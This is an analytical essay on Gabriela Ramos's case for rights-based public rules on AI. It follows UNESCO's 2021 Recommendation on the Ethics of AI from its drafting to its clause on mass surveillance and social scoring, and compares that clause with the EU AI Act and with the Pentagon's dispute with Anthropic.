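# Gabriela Ramos on human rights as the foundation of AI governance

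## Ramos, UNESCO and the 2021 Recommendation

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and diplomat who led the work on artificial intelligence at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The main result was UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* ("the Recommendation"), which member states adopted on 23 November 2021 and UNESCO published in 2022. Ramos argues that governments should set public rules for AI, that the rules should rest on human rights and human dignity (the equal and inherent worth of every person), and that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough. The Recommendation is itself voluntary for the governments that adopted it, so her argument depends partly on how it differs from a company's code of ethics and from a treaty.

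### Career

Ramos worked from 2000 to 2020 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that coordinates economic policy. She first ran its Mexico centre. From 2008 she was chief of staff to the Secretary-General and the OECD's "sherpa", the official who negotiates texts ahead of the G7 and G20 summits. According to the World Science Forum, she contributed to the G20's adoption of principles on AI, so she already knew how governments negotiate such a text when she moved to UNESCO.

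In 2020 Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed Ramos Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, a post that heads the department for the ethics of science and technology. Mexico later nominated Ramos to succeed Azoulay, and the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* (2025) lists her as one of three candidates. She then withdrew.

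As of 2026, she is a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Gabriela Ramos*. She also sits on the mission committee of the food company Danone and co-chairs the Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures, which is developing a framework for how companies should report their social effects.

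### How UNESCO made the Recommendation

The project began before Ramos joined the agency. Azoulay told journalists that it started in 2018, according to the IPS report *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). In November 2019 the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, instructed the Director-General to prepare an international instrument on AI ethics and submit it within two years. The member states also decided then that it would be a recommendation rather than a treaty.

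Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions in March 2020, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, chaired the group. They worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May. A public consultation followed from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, about 500 more in workshops, and over 50,000 comments in all. Ramos moderated a session in July at which 37 UN bodies discussed the draft, according to India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*. The experts revised their text by early September. Then 48 member states sent written comments, and UNESCO's staff spent the first two months of 2021 incorporating those comments.

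Delegates from 102 member states then negotiated the text online in April and June 2021, with Kuwaiti diplomat Adam Al Mulla in the chair. They got through only the first 25 paragraphs in April, so they held another twelve days of informal talks and went through more than 300 amendments to the next 108 paragraphs, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021).

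One of their disputes bears directly on Ramos's later argument. The experts had written in their 2020 draft that ethical values "can powerfully shape" rights-based policies and legal norms, and they had put ethics first in the list of what a framework for AI rests on. Some governments worried that readers would conclude that human rights were no longer fit for purpose and that ethics should replace them. The chair of the expert group assured the meeting that nobody meant to replace law. Delegates still "insisted on a clear hierarchy", in the words of UNESCO's rapporteur, with human rights law as the most important source. The adopted wording is weaker, stating that ethical values "can help develop and implement" such policies and norms, and legal frameworks and human rights now come before ethics in the list. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights from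 a different paragraph, but the other delegates kept it. Government negotiators are thus partly responsible for the prominence of human rights in the final text.

Project Syndicate's *Gabriela Ramos* credits Ramos with having overseen the development of the Recommendation, which is about right. In *From code to cooperation*, Ramos (2025) writes that she is "proud to have led Unesco's work in developing and deploying" it, and credits Ruttkamp-Bloem with leading the drafting. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Gabriela Ramos*, less carefully calls her the "architect" of the standard. The official record fits a more administrative role. Her office supported the experts and later the negotiators. At the June session, she defended UNESCO's plan to develop assessment tools after Russia had objected to it, and delegates asked her to clarify which of UNESCO's ethics bodies the text should name.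 She did not draft the text as a member of the expert group, and she had no vote on it. Azoulay appointed the experts, convened the negotiation and presented the result to the public.

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without counting votes, on Tuesday 23 November 2021. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* places the adoption on a Thursday, probably because Azoulay presented the text to the press that day. UNESCO had 193 members at the time. Ramos and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both give 194, the total after the United States rejoined in 2023. The United States had followed the 2021 negotiation as an observer and took no part in the adoption.

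### What the text contains

The Recommendation consists of a preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs. It first sets out four values, beginning with human rights and human dignity. Ten principles then make these values specific enough to check against a particular system. Under the principle of proportionality, for example, a measure must suit a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim needs. The same heading includes the provision that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Most of the remaining text covers what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data, education, gender, labour and health.

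The spring 2021 draft contained around 100 detailed policy recommendations, with no indication of which mattered most, according to *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), a commentary by Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and digital policy. Most of the recommendations are for governments, though companies also have duties under the text, including respecting human rights.

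The Recommendation deliberately gives no fixed definition of AI, since its drafters expected any definition to go out of date. It instead covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which is broad enough to include both the police software of 2021 and the chatbots and AI agents that came later.

### What "voluntary" means here

UNESCO's constitution provides for two kinds of instrument, conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds only the states that ratify it, or formally consent to be bound. A recommendation needs a simple majority, and no state signs or ratifies it. UNESCO's 1960 Convention against Discrimination in Education is binding, whereas its recommendations on teachers or adult education are not, although states are "politically and morally obliged" to carry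 them out, according to the Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments*.

A recommendation does impose some procedural duties. UNESCO's constitution requires each member state to put the text before its competent national authorities within a year. Azoulay also announced that UNESCO would ask governments to report regularly on their progress. Reporting that it had done nothing would embarrass a government but would not break the law.

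The AI text is more explicit on this point than it needed to be. In its operative part, the General Conference asks governments to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures. The phrase was missing from the experts' 2020 draft. Russia proposed it during the negotiation, and several delegations replied that it was already implied, but everyone then accepted it. The phrase is not standard either. The resolution proposed in UNESCO's *Draft Revised 1974 Recommendation concerning Education for International Understanding, Cooperation and Peace* (2023), which followed the same procedure, has no such words.

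The addition changed little legally, because the recommendation would not have been binding without the phrase either, but it did affect the bargaining. Delegates agreed not to weaken the paragraph on the role of business too much, partly because, as UNESCO's rapporteur noted, they had just made the whole text expressly voluntary. They accepted strong language more readily because it carried no legal obligation, so it is misleading to quote the Recommendation's firmest sentences as though they were law.

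The voluntary clause applies only to the Recommendation. Under the Recommendation's last paragraph, no one may interpret the text as replacing or altering states' obligations under international law. A government that ignores the Recommendation must still meet its obligations under the human rights treaties it has joined.

### One camera system under four kinds of rule

People debating AI governance often confuse ethics principles, technical standards, soft law and human rights law. To see how they differ, suppose a police force buys a face-recognition system and connects it to the cameras in a railway station, so that the software compares every passing face with a list of wanted people.

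The vendor may have published ethics principles in which it promises fairness and human oversight. This is self-regulation, because the company sets and enforces its own rules. Its managers decide what fairness requires of this product, whether to sell it to this police force, and when to rewrite the principles. A traveller whom the system wrongly picks out cannot normally sue based on the principles alone. Outsiders can hold the vendor to its promise only if some other rule allows it, for instance if the vendor repeated the promise in its contract with the police, or if a consumer authority can show that the vendor misled its customers.

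A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to build, test or manage a product. For this system, it might specify how to measure false matches, in what lighting, and whether to report errors separately by sex or skin tone. Following it is optional unless a law or contract requires it. The Recommendation calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". But measuring a system well does not settle whether the police should use it, because software that almost never makes a mistake can still track everyone who changes trains.

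Soft law, meaning international texts that states agree to without being legally bound by them, does address that question. Under the Recommendation, a public authority should decide whether using AI is appropriate before choosing a method. If the system would violate the state's human rights obligations, the state should prohibit its use. If the authority goes ahead, the method must be proportionate to a legitimate aim and have rigorous scientific foundations, and because this is law enforcement, an independent body should monitor the effects. A person whose rights are affected by a decision should be able to learn the reasons for it and put their case to a staff member with the power to correct the decision.

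The Recommendation is addressed mainly to governments, and no court can enforce it as it stands. But opposition politicians and campaigners can measure a government's conduct against standards it has accepted. While the text was still a draft, Global Partners Digital argued that it also mattered because many states, with no global treaty on AI in prospect, would look to soft law for guidance when they wrote their own policies. A parliament can also copy any of the provisions into a statute, which then binds the police like any other law.

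International human rights law already binds the state, through the treaties it has ratified and through customary rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, protects privacy, peaceful assembly and equality before the law. The police would need a legal basis for scanning the station, and the scanning would have to be necessary and proportionate. Anyone who believes the scanning violated their rights can seek a remedy, in which an authority stops the harm, corrects it or compensates for it. Depending on the country, they can go to a national court, then perhaps to a regional one such as the European Court of Human Rights.

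Such cases can succeed. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who had challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The judges found a breach of the right to private life because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. They did not rule out all police use of the technology.

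Human rights law also has a gap, because the treaties bind states and not the vendor. States must protect people from abuses by companies, which they do mostly through national legislation. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what companies themselves should do, but they are also soft law. If a shopping centre bought the same cameras, a shopper's chances of winning a case against the owner would depend largely on whether the country had a data protection or anti-discrimination law that covered their use.

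## Her argument for rights-based public rules

Ramos wants governments to write the laws that would fill this gap. She makes her case across several texts. In December 2022 she published an essay with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, called *AI in the Common Interest*. In 2023 she signed the foreword to *Key facts*, a brochure about the Recommendation from UNESCO (2023). The same year she wrote an article on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, for an Indian development journal: *Governing GenAI for all and for good*. A newspaper essay, *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, followed in March 2026. Put in order, her argument runs:

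1. Without effective rules, AI reproduces existing discrimination, creates new inequalities and threatens human rights (December 2022 and 2023).
2. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, control the technology and the underlying data (December 2022 and 2023).
3. Commercial and geopolitical interests outweigh the voluntary principles that some of these companies have adopted (2023 and March 2026).
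4. Stepping in only after the damage is expensive and, with AI, may not be enough (December 2022).
5. Governments can regulate AI if they invest in the expertise (2023).
6. Therefore governments should set rules in advance, assign liability for harm, and make sure that people who suffer it can get redress (2023).

### Discrimination and concentrated control

Ramos and Mazzucato support the first premise with an experiment in which robots running a machine-learning algorithm became openly racist and sexist. They also warn that software for managing welfare benefits may discriminate against families in real need. In Research Professional News' *UN science agency proposes strict ethical guidelines*, Ramos speaks of "thousands of examples" of harm.

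UNESCO's brochure has firmer numbers. In one study of diabetic eye disease, diagnostic software was right for 73% of people with lighter skin and 60.5% of people with darker skin. In another study, 20% more men than women received a Facebook advertisement for science and engineering careers. The researchers in the second study, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, traced the gap to the price of advertising. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so software that keeps costs down shows them fewer advertisements. The brochure attributes the gap to biased training data, but cleaner data would not have helped, so the study is better evidence for Ramos's worry about commercial incentives. None of these examples compares the software with the doctors or officials it might replace, so they show that AI can discriminate, but not whether it makes discrimination worse overall.

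The second premise is based on China and the United States accounting for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. In 2023 Ramos wrote that the two countries own "most of the innovations", but an investment figure isn't enough to support that claim. The concentration itself does seem real. According to *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that looks back at the 2022 piece, a small group of companies now controls most of the leading models as well as the chips and cloud systems that run them.

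Ramos has since qualified the premise. In June 2025 she wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had proved that foundational AI was no longer exclusive to Big Tech, and in March 2026 she noted that the cost of AI applications had fallen by as much as 90%. Cheaper applications help small companies that want to use AI more than they help governments trying to influence how the most advanced models are built. Even with DeepSeek's success, the same two countries still lead.

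### Why voluntary principles are not enough

Ramos's argument for public rules applies even when companies have good intentions. In the 2023 article, she credits Microsoft with proposing a licensing regime for the most powerful models, and the Indian software association NASSCOM with publishing guidelines for generative AI. But she thinks such companies are a minority, and their principles remain voluntary. Her 2026 essay starts from the US defence department's decision to penalise the AI developer Anthropic for restricting how the department could use the company's technology. Ramos concludes that when basic ethical limits depend on a private company, public oversight has already failed.

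The harder problem is that governments are part of the rivalry she describes, so they may have little reason to write strict rules for the companies they are competing to attract. In 2026 she wrote that they hesitate to impose rules that might drive investors away, and that competition pushes them into "a race to the bottom". She complains that press coverage of the 2025 AI summit in Paris concentrated on the investment France had secured.

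Ramos argues that countries need not all move together. In *Interview with Gabriela Ramos* (2025), she calls it an illusion to expect ambitious universal agreements without the support of major players, and prefers coalitions of willing countries. She also concedes, "Maybe we're not yet governing the big global platforms." In 2026 she adds that governments can use their purchasing, worth roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries, to demand safety tests, transparency and a way to challenge harmful decisions. That figure overstates their leverage over AI companies because it covers everything governments buy, including roads and hospital beds. She accepts that procurement is not enough and wants legislation to follow.

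Her language about self-regulation also became more confident than events justified. In 2022 Ramos and Mazzucato wrote that the era of light-touch self-regulation "must end". In 2023 Ramos wrote that it "is ending for good", and in her foreword to UNESCO's brochure she said that the Recommendation "clearly signals the end" of the self-regulatory model. That is her interpretation, since the Recommendation calls for legislation but also encourages companies to develop their own human rights checks and consider appointing ethics officers. In September 2026 President Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Her 2023 forecast therefore does not hold for the United States, though the 2022 demand still makes sense.

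### Rules in advance, liability and redress

Ramos and Mazzucato compare AI with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to intervene at great public expense. The financial crisis is the better comparison, since no lightly regulated industry caused the pandemic. They add that with AI, a late intervention might fail because developers are often surprised by how powerful their systems are.

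In 2023 Ramos concluded that AI, "like any other major product", should pass tests for safety and trustworthiness before launch. She suggested that governments seriously consider independent agencies to assess and license AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new medicine can go on sale.

The UNESCO Recommendation is milder. It asks "AI actors", a term that includes the developers themselves, to broadly test systems that could put human rights at risk before releasing them. It mentions certification as a form of "soft governance" and warns against burdening small companies with it. The journal labelled the views in Ramos's article as personal, so the licensing agency is best read as her own proposal.

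She says it is a myth that nobody can regulate AI. Some opponents of regulation argue that if one country restrains its companies, others will fill the gap. Ramos replies that people could say the same about chemical and biological weapons, where regulation has generally worked. But inspectors can look for chemical stockpiles and factories, whereas anyone can copy a published AI model. She responds more convincingly to a second objection, that governments lack the expertise, by saying they should hire and train people. She and Mazzucato had already argued that outsourcing was preventing governments from building that capacity.

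Liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, matters because somebody has to pay for redress. The brochure gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. If the software makes a mistake and nobody takes ultimate responsibility for the decision, the applicant has no clear way to appeal. In 2026 Ramos called on governments never to grant AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property or be sued in its own name. Responsibility would then always rest with a human being or an institution. The Recommendation contains the same rule and ties each actor's liability to its role in the system's life cycle.

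But suppose the bank bought its software from a supplier, which had built it on a third company's model. The ban on legal personhood rules out only the software as a defendant. A parliament would still have to decide which of the three companies pays and whether the applicant must prove that one of them was careless. Ramos calls for liability regimes but does not choose among these options.

### The call for a pause

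In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. UNESCO responded by urging governments to implement the Recommendation without delay. Ramos agreed in her article, writing that "we do not need a pause; we need to redouble efforts" to help governments shape the technology.

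Ramos considers a pause unnecessary, though she does not argue that it would do harm. She says the Recommendation already provides "the necessary guarantees" for the most advanced models, which is a strong claim for a text that governments apply voluntarily. Her proposed licensing agency would also hold products back, but it would block their release until it had assessed them, as with medicines, whereas a pause would stop training.

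The politics of a slowdown have changed since then. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have backed the idea. This version of a slowdown is meant to allow time for the kind of oversight Ramos wants.

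It is unclear whether she has changed her mind. In *Supervisión global de la IA ya* ("Global oversight of AI now"), published in October 2026, Ramos (2026) returned to a question she had raised with Mazzucato, about who takes responsibility when something goes wrong with AI. She wrote that it still had no answer, even after the UN Security Council had met. A person can demand global oversight with or without a pause, so her demand does not show that she has changed her mind. The sentence from 2023 remains her clearest statement on the subject.

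### Does she oppose technical standards?

Ramos puts rights and values ahead of technology, but she also supports technical standards. She criticizes self-regulation, and in 2026 she uses compulsory standards as her model. She points out that drug companies must meet safety standards before releasing a medicine and that builders must certify the structural safety of their bridges, and she wants the same scrutiny for high-risk AI. In the 2022 essay, she and Mazzucato also ask governments to support "interoperable protocols and metrics" across ministries so that departments can share information.

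Her most direct remarks on the subject come from a UN summit in Geneva in May 2024, where she appeared with Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that develops standards for communications technology. In the machine-made transcript published as Digital Watch's *From principles to implementation* (2024), Ramos lists "the standards in ITU" among the UN work on AI that people should use. She says of the international consensus on AI ethics that "it's not about the technologies", and that the aim is for technology to enhance human rights, dignity and well-being. She adds that governments are "first and foremost" responsible for governing AI well. Lamanauskas made the explicit call for international technical standards while summing up the day's discussions, though an automatic summary on the same page attributes it to both speakers.

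She endorses standards in passing and puts governments in charge, but she does not explain in these texts how standards and rights should fit together. Paragraph 47 of the Recommendation is more explicit, calling for open standards and interoperability to make collaboration easier. ITU's *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* adds that the UN Human Rights Council wants standard-setters to take account of privacy, freedom of expression and access to information.

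If Ramos does want standards backed by law, a version of her complaint about Big Tech writing the rules applies to them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, which she praises, authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the law's requirements if it meets the official European standards covering them. The committees that write those standards therefore have a large say in what the law requires in practice, and company engineers often sit on them. Agreeing on standards is also harder for AI than for bridges, because everyone wants a bridge to stay up, but people disagree about what would make a loan decision fair.

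### The four values and why dignity comes first

A government could accept all of Ramos's premises and still write rules that protected only consumers or competition. The 2022 essay mentions human rights once and appeals mainly to the common good. The commitment to rights in her argument comes mainly from the Recommendation.

Ramos's summaries of the values in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence vary slightly. In the 2023 foreword she names human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability. Her article from the same year adds gender equality, and by June 2025 she had also added inclusion. She describes the rule of law as the principle that matters "above all", although it is not one of the Recommendation's ten principles. UNESCO's brochure gives the four official values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness;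 and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

Paragraphs 9 to 24 of UNESCO's Recommendation explain its values. Everyone involved with an AI system should respect them, and governments should write them into law where needed. No person or community should suffer harm or subordination at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, and nobody should treat people as objects, for example when AI helps care for children or older people. Companies and developers should reduce the carbon footprint of their systems. People should stay free to choose how they live, including whether to use AI at all. The last value, which is the least like a legal rule, calls for an "uncalculated bond of solidarity" between people and for AI that does not turn groups against each other.

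Dignity comes first because paragraph 13 makes it the foundation of the whole system of human rights. This follows the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose preamble derives rights from dignity. On this view, a government does not grant people their rights and cannot withdraw them even if a new system would be useful to the majority. People disagree about what dignity demands, so the paragraph links it to rights "as established by international law", which courts have spent decades interpreting.

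Gender equality is the closest to existing law of the themes Ramos places beside rights. States already have a treaty on discrimination against women, which the preamble to the Recommendation cites. Her contribution is to apply it to the digital economy, and she notes that only 21% of women in low-income countries use the internet. The environment is more of an addition to existing law. She gives the example of a single language model, BLOOM, whose training consumed as much energy as an average American household uses in 41 years.

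Inclusion is the part of her argument that courts could least enforce. Ramos writes about the half of the world without adequate internet access, and about the poorly paid "ghost workers" who help to train AI models. A worker may be able to sue over unlawful conditions, but no court can give a country its fair share of the gains from AI. In her 2025 interview, she says ethics means asking "Who wins? Who loses?" as well as whether a technology enhances human rights.

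### How paragraph 11 settles conflicts

The Recommendation provides for conflicts between these values. Paragraph 11 calls for an assessment of each situation that takes account of proportionality and complies with human rights. Any limit on a right must also have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

The eye-disease software worked less well for people with darker skin. A health ministry might try to improve it by making clinics hand over more eye scans from darker-skinned patients, with or without the patients' consent. The plan would make the software fairer but limit those patients' privacy. The ministry would first need a legal basis, normally a statute. The plan would have to be a reasonable response to the problem, so there should be evidence that missing data caused the errors. It would fail the test of necessity if enough patients would volunteer their scans.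 Even if they would not, the gain in accuracy would have to justify the intrusion, and the ministry would probably have to restrict who could see the scans and how long it kept them.

Other conflicts do not limit anyone's rights. For example, training a model in dozens of small languages serves diversity but uses more electricity. In such cases, paragraph 11 requires only the general assessment, not a four-part test, even if the decision sacrifices the environment. The four values are therefore not equal in practice, even though the paragraph calls all of them desirable in themselves.

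Passing the tests is not enough to justify a limit, either. Limits must also be consistent with a state's obligations under international law, and some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. When there are rights on both sides, as with the patients' privacy and their equal access to good health care, the tests rule out some options but do not determine which of the others is best. Paragraph 11 recommends consulting the people affected and carrying out an impact assessment, but it does not specify who makes the final decision.

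## Mass surveillance and social scoring

Paragraph 11 of the Recommendation leaves most conflicts to case-by-case judgement, but in the last sentence of paragraph 26, governments agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The scope of that sentence is hard to determine because it comes at the end of a more general test and the text defines neither term.

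### The test in paragraph 26

The test builds on paragraph 25 of UNESCO's Recommendation, under which nobody should use AI to do more than a legitimate aim requires. Where harm is possible, somebody should assess the risk and take steps to prevent it. Under paragraph 26, anyone who chooses to use an AI system should then be able to show that:

1. the method is appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim;
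2. it does not infringe the Recommendation's values and, in particular, its use does not violate human rights;
3. it suits the context and has rigorous scientific foundations.

A system has to meet all three conditions. Software whose use violates people's rights fails even if it is very accurate, and so does harmless software with no good science behind it. A human should also make the final decision when the effects may be hard to reverse or lives are at stake.

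The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance follows immediately and begins "In particular". It seems best read as ruling out both uses, because it has no exceptions, and the existing test would have been enough if the drafters had wanted governments to weigh each programme separately. A government could instead read the sentence as an example of what usually fails the test, and argue that its own surveillance programme passes. It could also point out that the drafters wrote "must not" about violating human rights but only "should not" about mass surveillance.

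### A late addition, and the word "ban"

The experts' first draft, which UNESCO issued in September 2020, did not include the sentence. Paragraph 26 of that draft ends with the rule on life-and-death decisions. The sentence was there in its final form by June 2021. It is unclear whether a government or UNESCO's staff proposed it.

Other changes from those months also made the paragraph stricter. The experts' test covered only "the choice of an AI method", while the adopted test also covers the choice to use AI at all. The explicit condition on human rights and the human decision where effects are hard to reverse are also new. Governments did not weaken this paragraph, even though some of them run programmes of the kind it rejects. IPS noted at the time that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations"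 without naming anyone.

Many readers learned of the sentence from accounts that called it a ban. The UN's announcement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Education Transformation Needed For ‘Inclusive, Just And Peaceful World’*, uses the phrase "explicitly bans". VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* repeats it almost word for word but adds that the policy is nonbinding. "Ban" is too strong, because the sentence uses "should not" and governments apply the text voluntarily.

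In the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Ramos objects to mass surveillance and social scoring because such technologies are "invasive" and "infringe on human rights and fundamental freedoms". IPS attributes a nearly identical remark to UNESCO and adds the complaint that people use the technologies "in a broad way". The South China Morning Post also wrote that the text "bans" both uses, but that was the newspaper's own word.

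That reason goes further than human rights law. In May 2021, while delegates were still negotiating, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a case brought by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and others that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated human rights because its safeguards were too weak. But the judges also held that a state may run a bulk interception programme if it has strong enough safeguards, including independent approval. If paragraph 26 rules out all surveillance of very large groups, the Recommendation is stricter than the court's ruling. If "mass surveillance" means only the kind that already violates rights, the sentence adds nothing to the second condition of the test.

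### A city-wide system and one named suspect

Suppose a city's police want to connect face-recognition software to every public camera and compare passers-by, live, with a list of 5,000 wanted people. Catching them is a legitimate aim. The cameras pick up two million faces a day, including those of 20 people on the list. If the software recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other people, officers will get about 218 alerts a day, of which about 200 will be wrong.

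Those invented figures matter to the first and third conditions. Even with an error rate of one in 10,000, only about one alert in twelve would be right, so the police would need evidence from real streets as well as the vendor's tests. They would also have to explain why they need every camera. If most arrests come from a few stations, the rest of the network goes beyond what the aim requires.

Now suppose the police are looking for one man. A shopkeeper has identified him as the person who robbed her, a judge has approved the search, and officers run his photograph through two hours of recordings from the surrounding streets. The software checks perhaps 3,000 faces. At the same error rate, the police should expect less than one false match, and an officer can compare any match with the photograph before making an arrest. The search is limited in time and place and starts from suspicion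 of a particular person, so it would probably pass if national law allows it.

The test separates these two cases fairly well. It is less helpful for deciding whether the city-wide system is mass surveillance, in which case the police should drop the plan without weighing anything. The police could argue that the software deletes every non-matching face within a second, so nobody is really monitoring the other passers-by. They could also argue that their purpose is to make arrests, and that the Recommendation refers to surveillance "purposes". A privacy campaigner would answer that the software still checks everyone without suspicion, and that somebody could later change the setting that deletes the faces. The text doesn't settle the question, but I think most readers would agree that the campaigner has the stronger argument, since a government could otherwise escape the rule by describing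 its purpose differently.

A live search of the whole city for one kidnapper is an even harder case, because the police suspect only one person but have to scan everybody to find him. A definition of mass surveillance could have dealt with this by setting how many people a system may scan, for how long, and what happens to their data. Without one, each government decides for itself. Paragraph 141 offers some protection because it bars anyone from reading the Recommendation as approval for acts that violate human rights, so the police cannot treat the missing definition as permission.

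### What China agreed to

Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* notes that China was among the states that adopted the text. China's adoption drew attention because many people in Europe and the United States associate the country with social scoring.

Politico's Melissa Heikkilä asked Ramos whether she believed China would comply. According to Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), a software company's summary of Heikkilä's article, Ramos did not comment, because the recommendations were voluntary. The summary adds that China had never before backed an international organisation's principles against using AI for mass surveillance. Ramos's silence is understandable, since her agency had just won China's agreement, but China was also the most important test case for the rule she was presenting.

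China may have had less social scoring to give up than outsiders assumed. Brussee, in *China’s social credit score*, an analysis for the German think tank MERICS, calls the system "more bogeyman than reality". Much of it consists of records and blacklists, many of them about companies, and there is no single national score that goes up and down with each citizen's behaviour. The best-known list covers people who refuse to obey a court order to pay a debt, and bars them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried local schemes that give residents points. A blacklist can still be unfair, especially to someone listed by mistake, but officials do not need AI to keep one.

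Brussee argues that people should worry more about other, more invasive surveillance, and not only in China. The evidence for this surveillance is stronger. The South China Morning Post cites a 2021 ranking of cities by surveillance cameras, from the British research firm Comparitech, in which 16 of the top 20 were Chinese. *The party's AI* (2025), published by ASPI, a think tank that gets much of its money from the Australian government, draws on tests of Chinese language models and on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It reports that the Communist Party uses AI to automate censorship, strengthen surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads, and that private firms compete to make censorship cheaper. Procurement documents are better evidence of what officials want to buy than of how well it works, but they show that China was still building such systems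 four years after it accepted paragraph 26.

### The EU's binding rule

Unlike the Recommendation, the European Union's AI Act defines social scoring. The Act prohibits AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

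If a city's housing office used AI to rank applicants and moved a family down the waiting list because the children often missed school, it would probably be breaking the law, because school attendance has nothing to do with the need for a flat. A bank that scored borrowers on whether they had repaid earlier loans would normally be acting lawfully, although it would have to meet the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Recommendation, either organisation could dispute whether it was engaged in social scoring.

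The prohibition has applied to both companies and public authorities since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks it has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibition had been in force for more than a year when Ramos mentioned, in her March 2026 essay, growing pressure on the European Commission to delay the Act.

The rule might not cover China's list of court debtors, even though European lawmakers seem to have had China in mind when they wrote it. Keeping people off planes because of a debt looks like bad treatment in an unrelated setting, but a court that puts a name on a list is not using an AI system to evaluate anyone. A precise definition makes a rule enforceable but can also exclude cases like this one.

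The Act restricts particular surveillance techniques but has no general ban on mass surveillance. For example, companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and police may not use live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes. One is finding a person suspected of a listed serious crime, such as kidnapping. The police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority, and must limit the search in time and place. European police could therefore search for the kidnapper in the earlier example if their country's law allowed it, but they could not run the permanent watchlist of 5,000 people across the whole city.

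### From "should not" to "firm prohibitions"

Ramos returned to the subject of surveillance after 2021. In 2023 she warned about the monitoring of dissidents, and in 2026 she wrote about it again because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the wording "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave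 Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar wording, and the company refused a day before the deadline. In early March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Ramos objects to leaving such limits to a company. She asked governments to establish "firm prohibitions" on mass surveillance, on taking people's data without consent, and on the use of AI for profiling and political manipulation. She wants legislation, which goes further than the Recommendation's voluntary "should not". She does not mention social scoring by name, though a ban on profiling would cover much of it. She also does not define mass surveillance, so a parliament that took her advice would still have to draft that definition, which is the difficult part.

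Ramos could have drawn more support for her argument from the phrase "any lawful use". If American law clearly prohibited AI mass surveillance, a contract that allowed every lawful use would not permit it, and Anthropic would have had less reason to insist on its own clause. But the law has gaps, and US agencies have, for instance, bought location data from commercial brokers instead of seeking a warrant. Anthropic's clause was also narrower than paragraph 26, because it protected only Americans. A company can reasonably choose which risks it will refuse to take part in, but people in other countries had no say in this choice.

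A law modelled on the EU's AI Act would not have closed the gap either, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation has no such exemption, but the Recommendation is not binding, and the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again.

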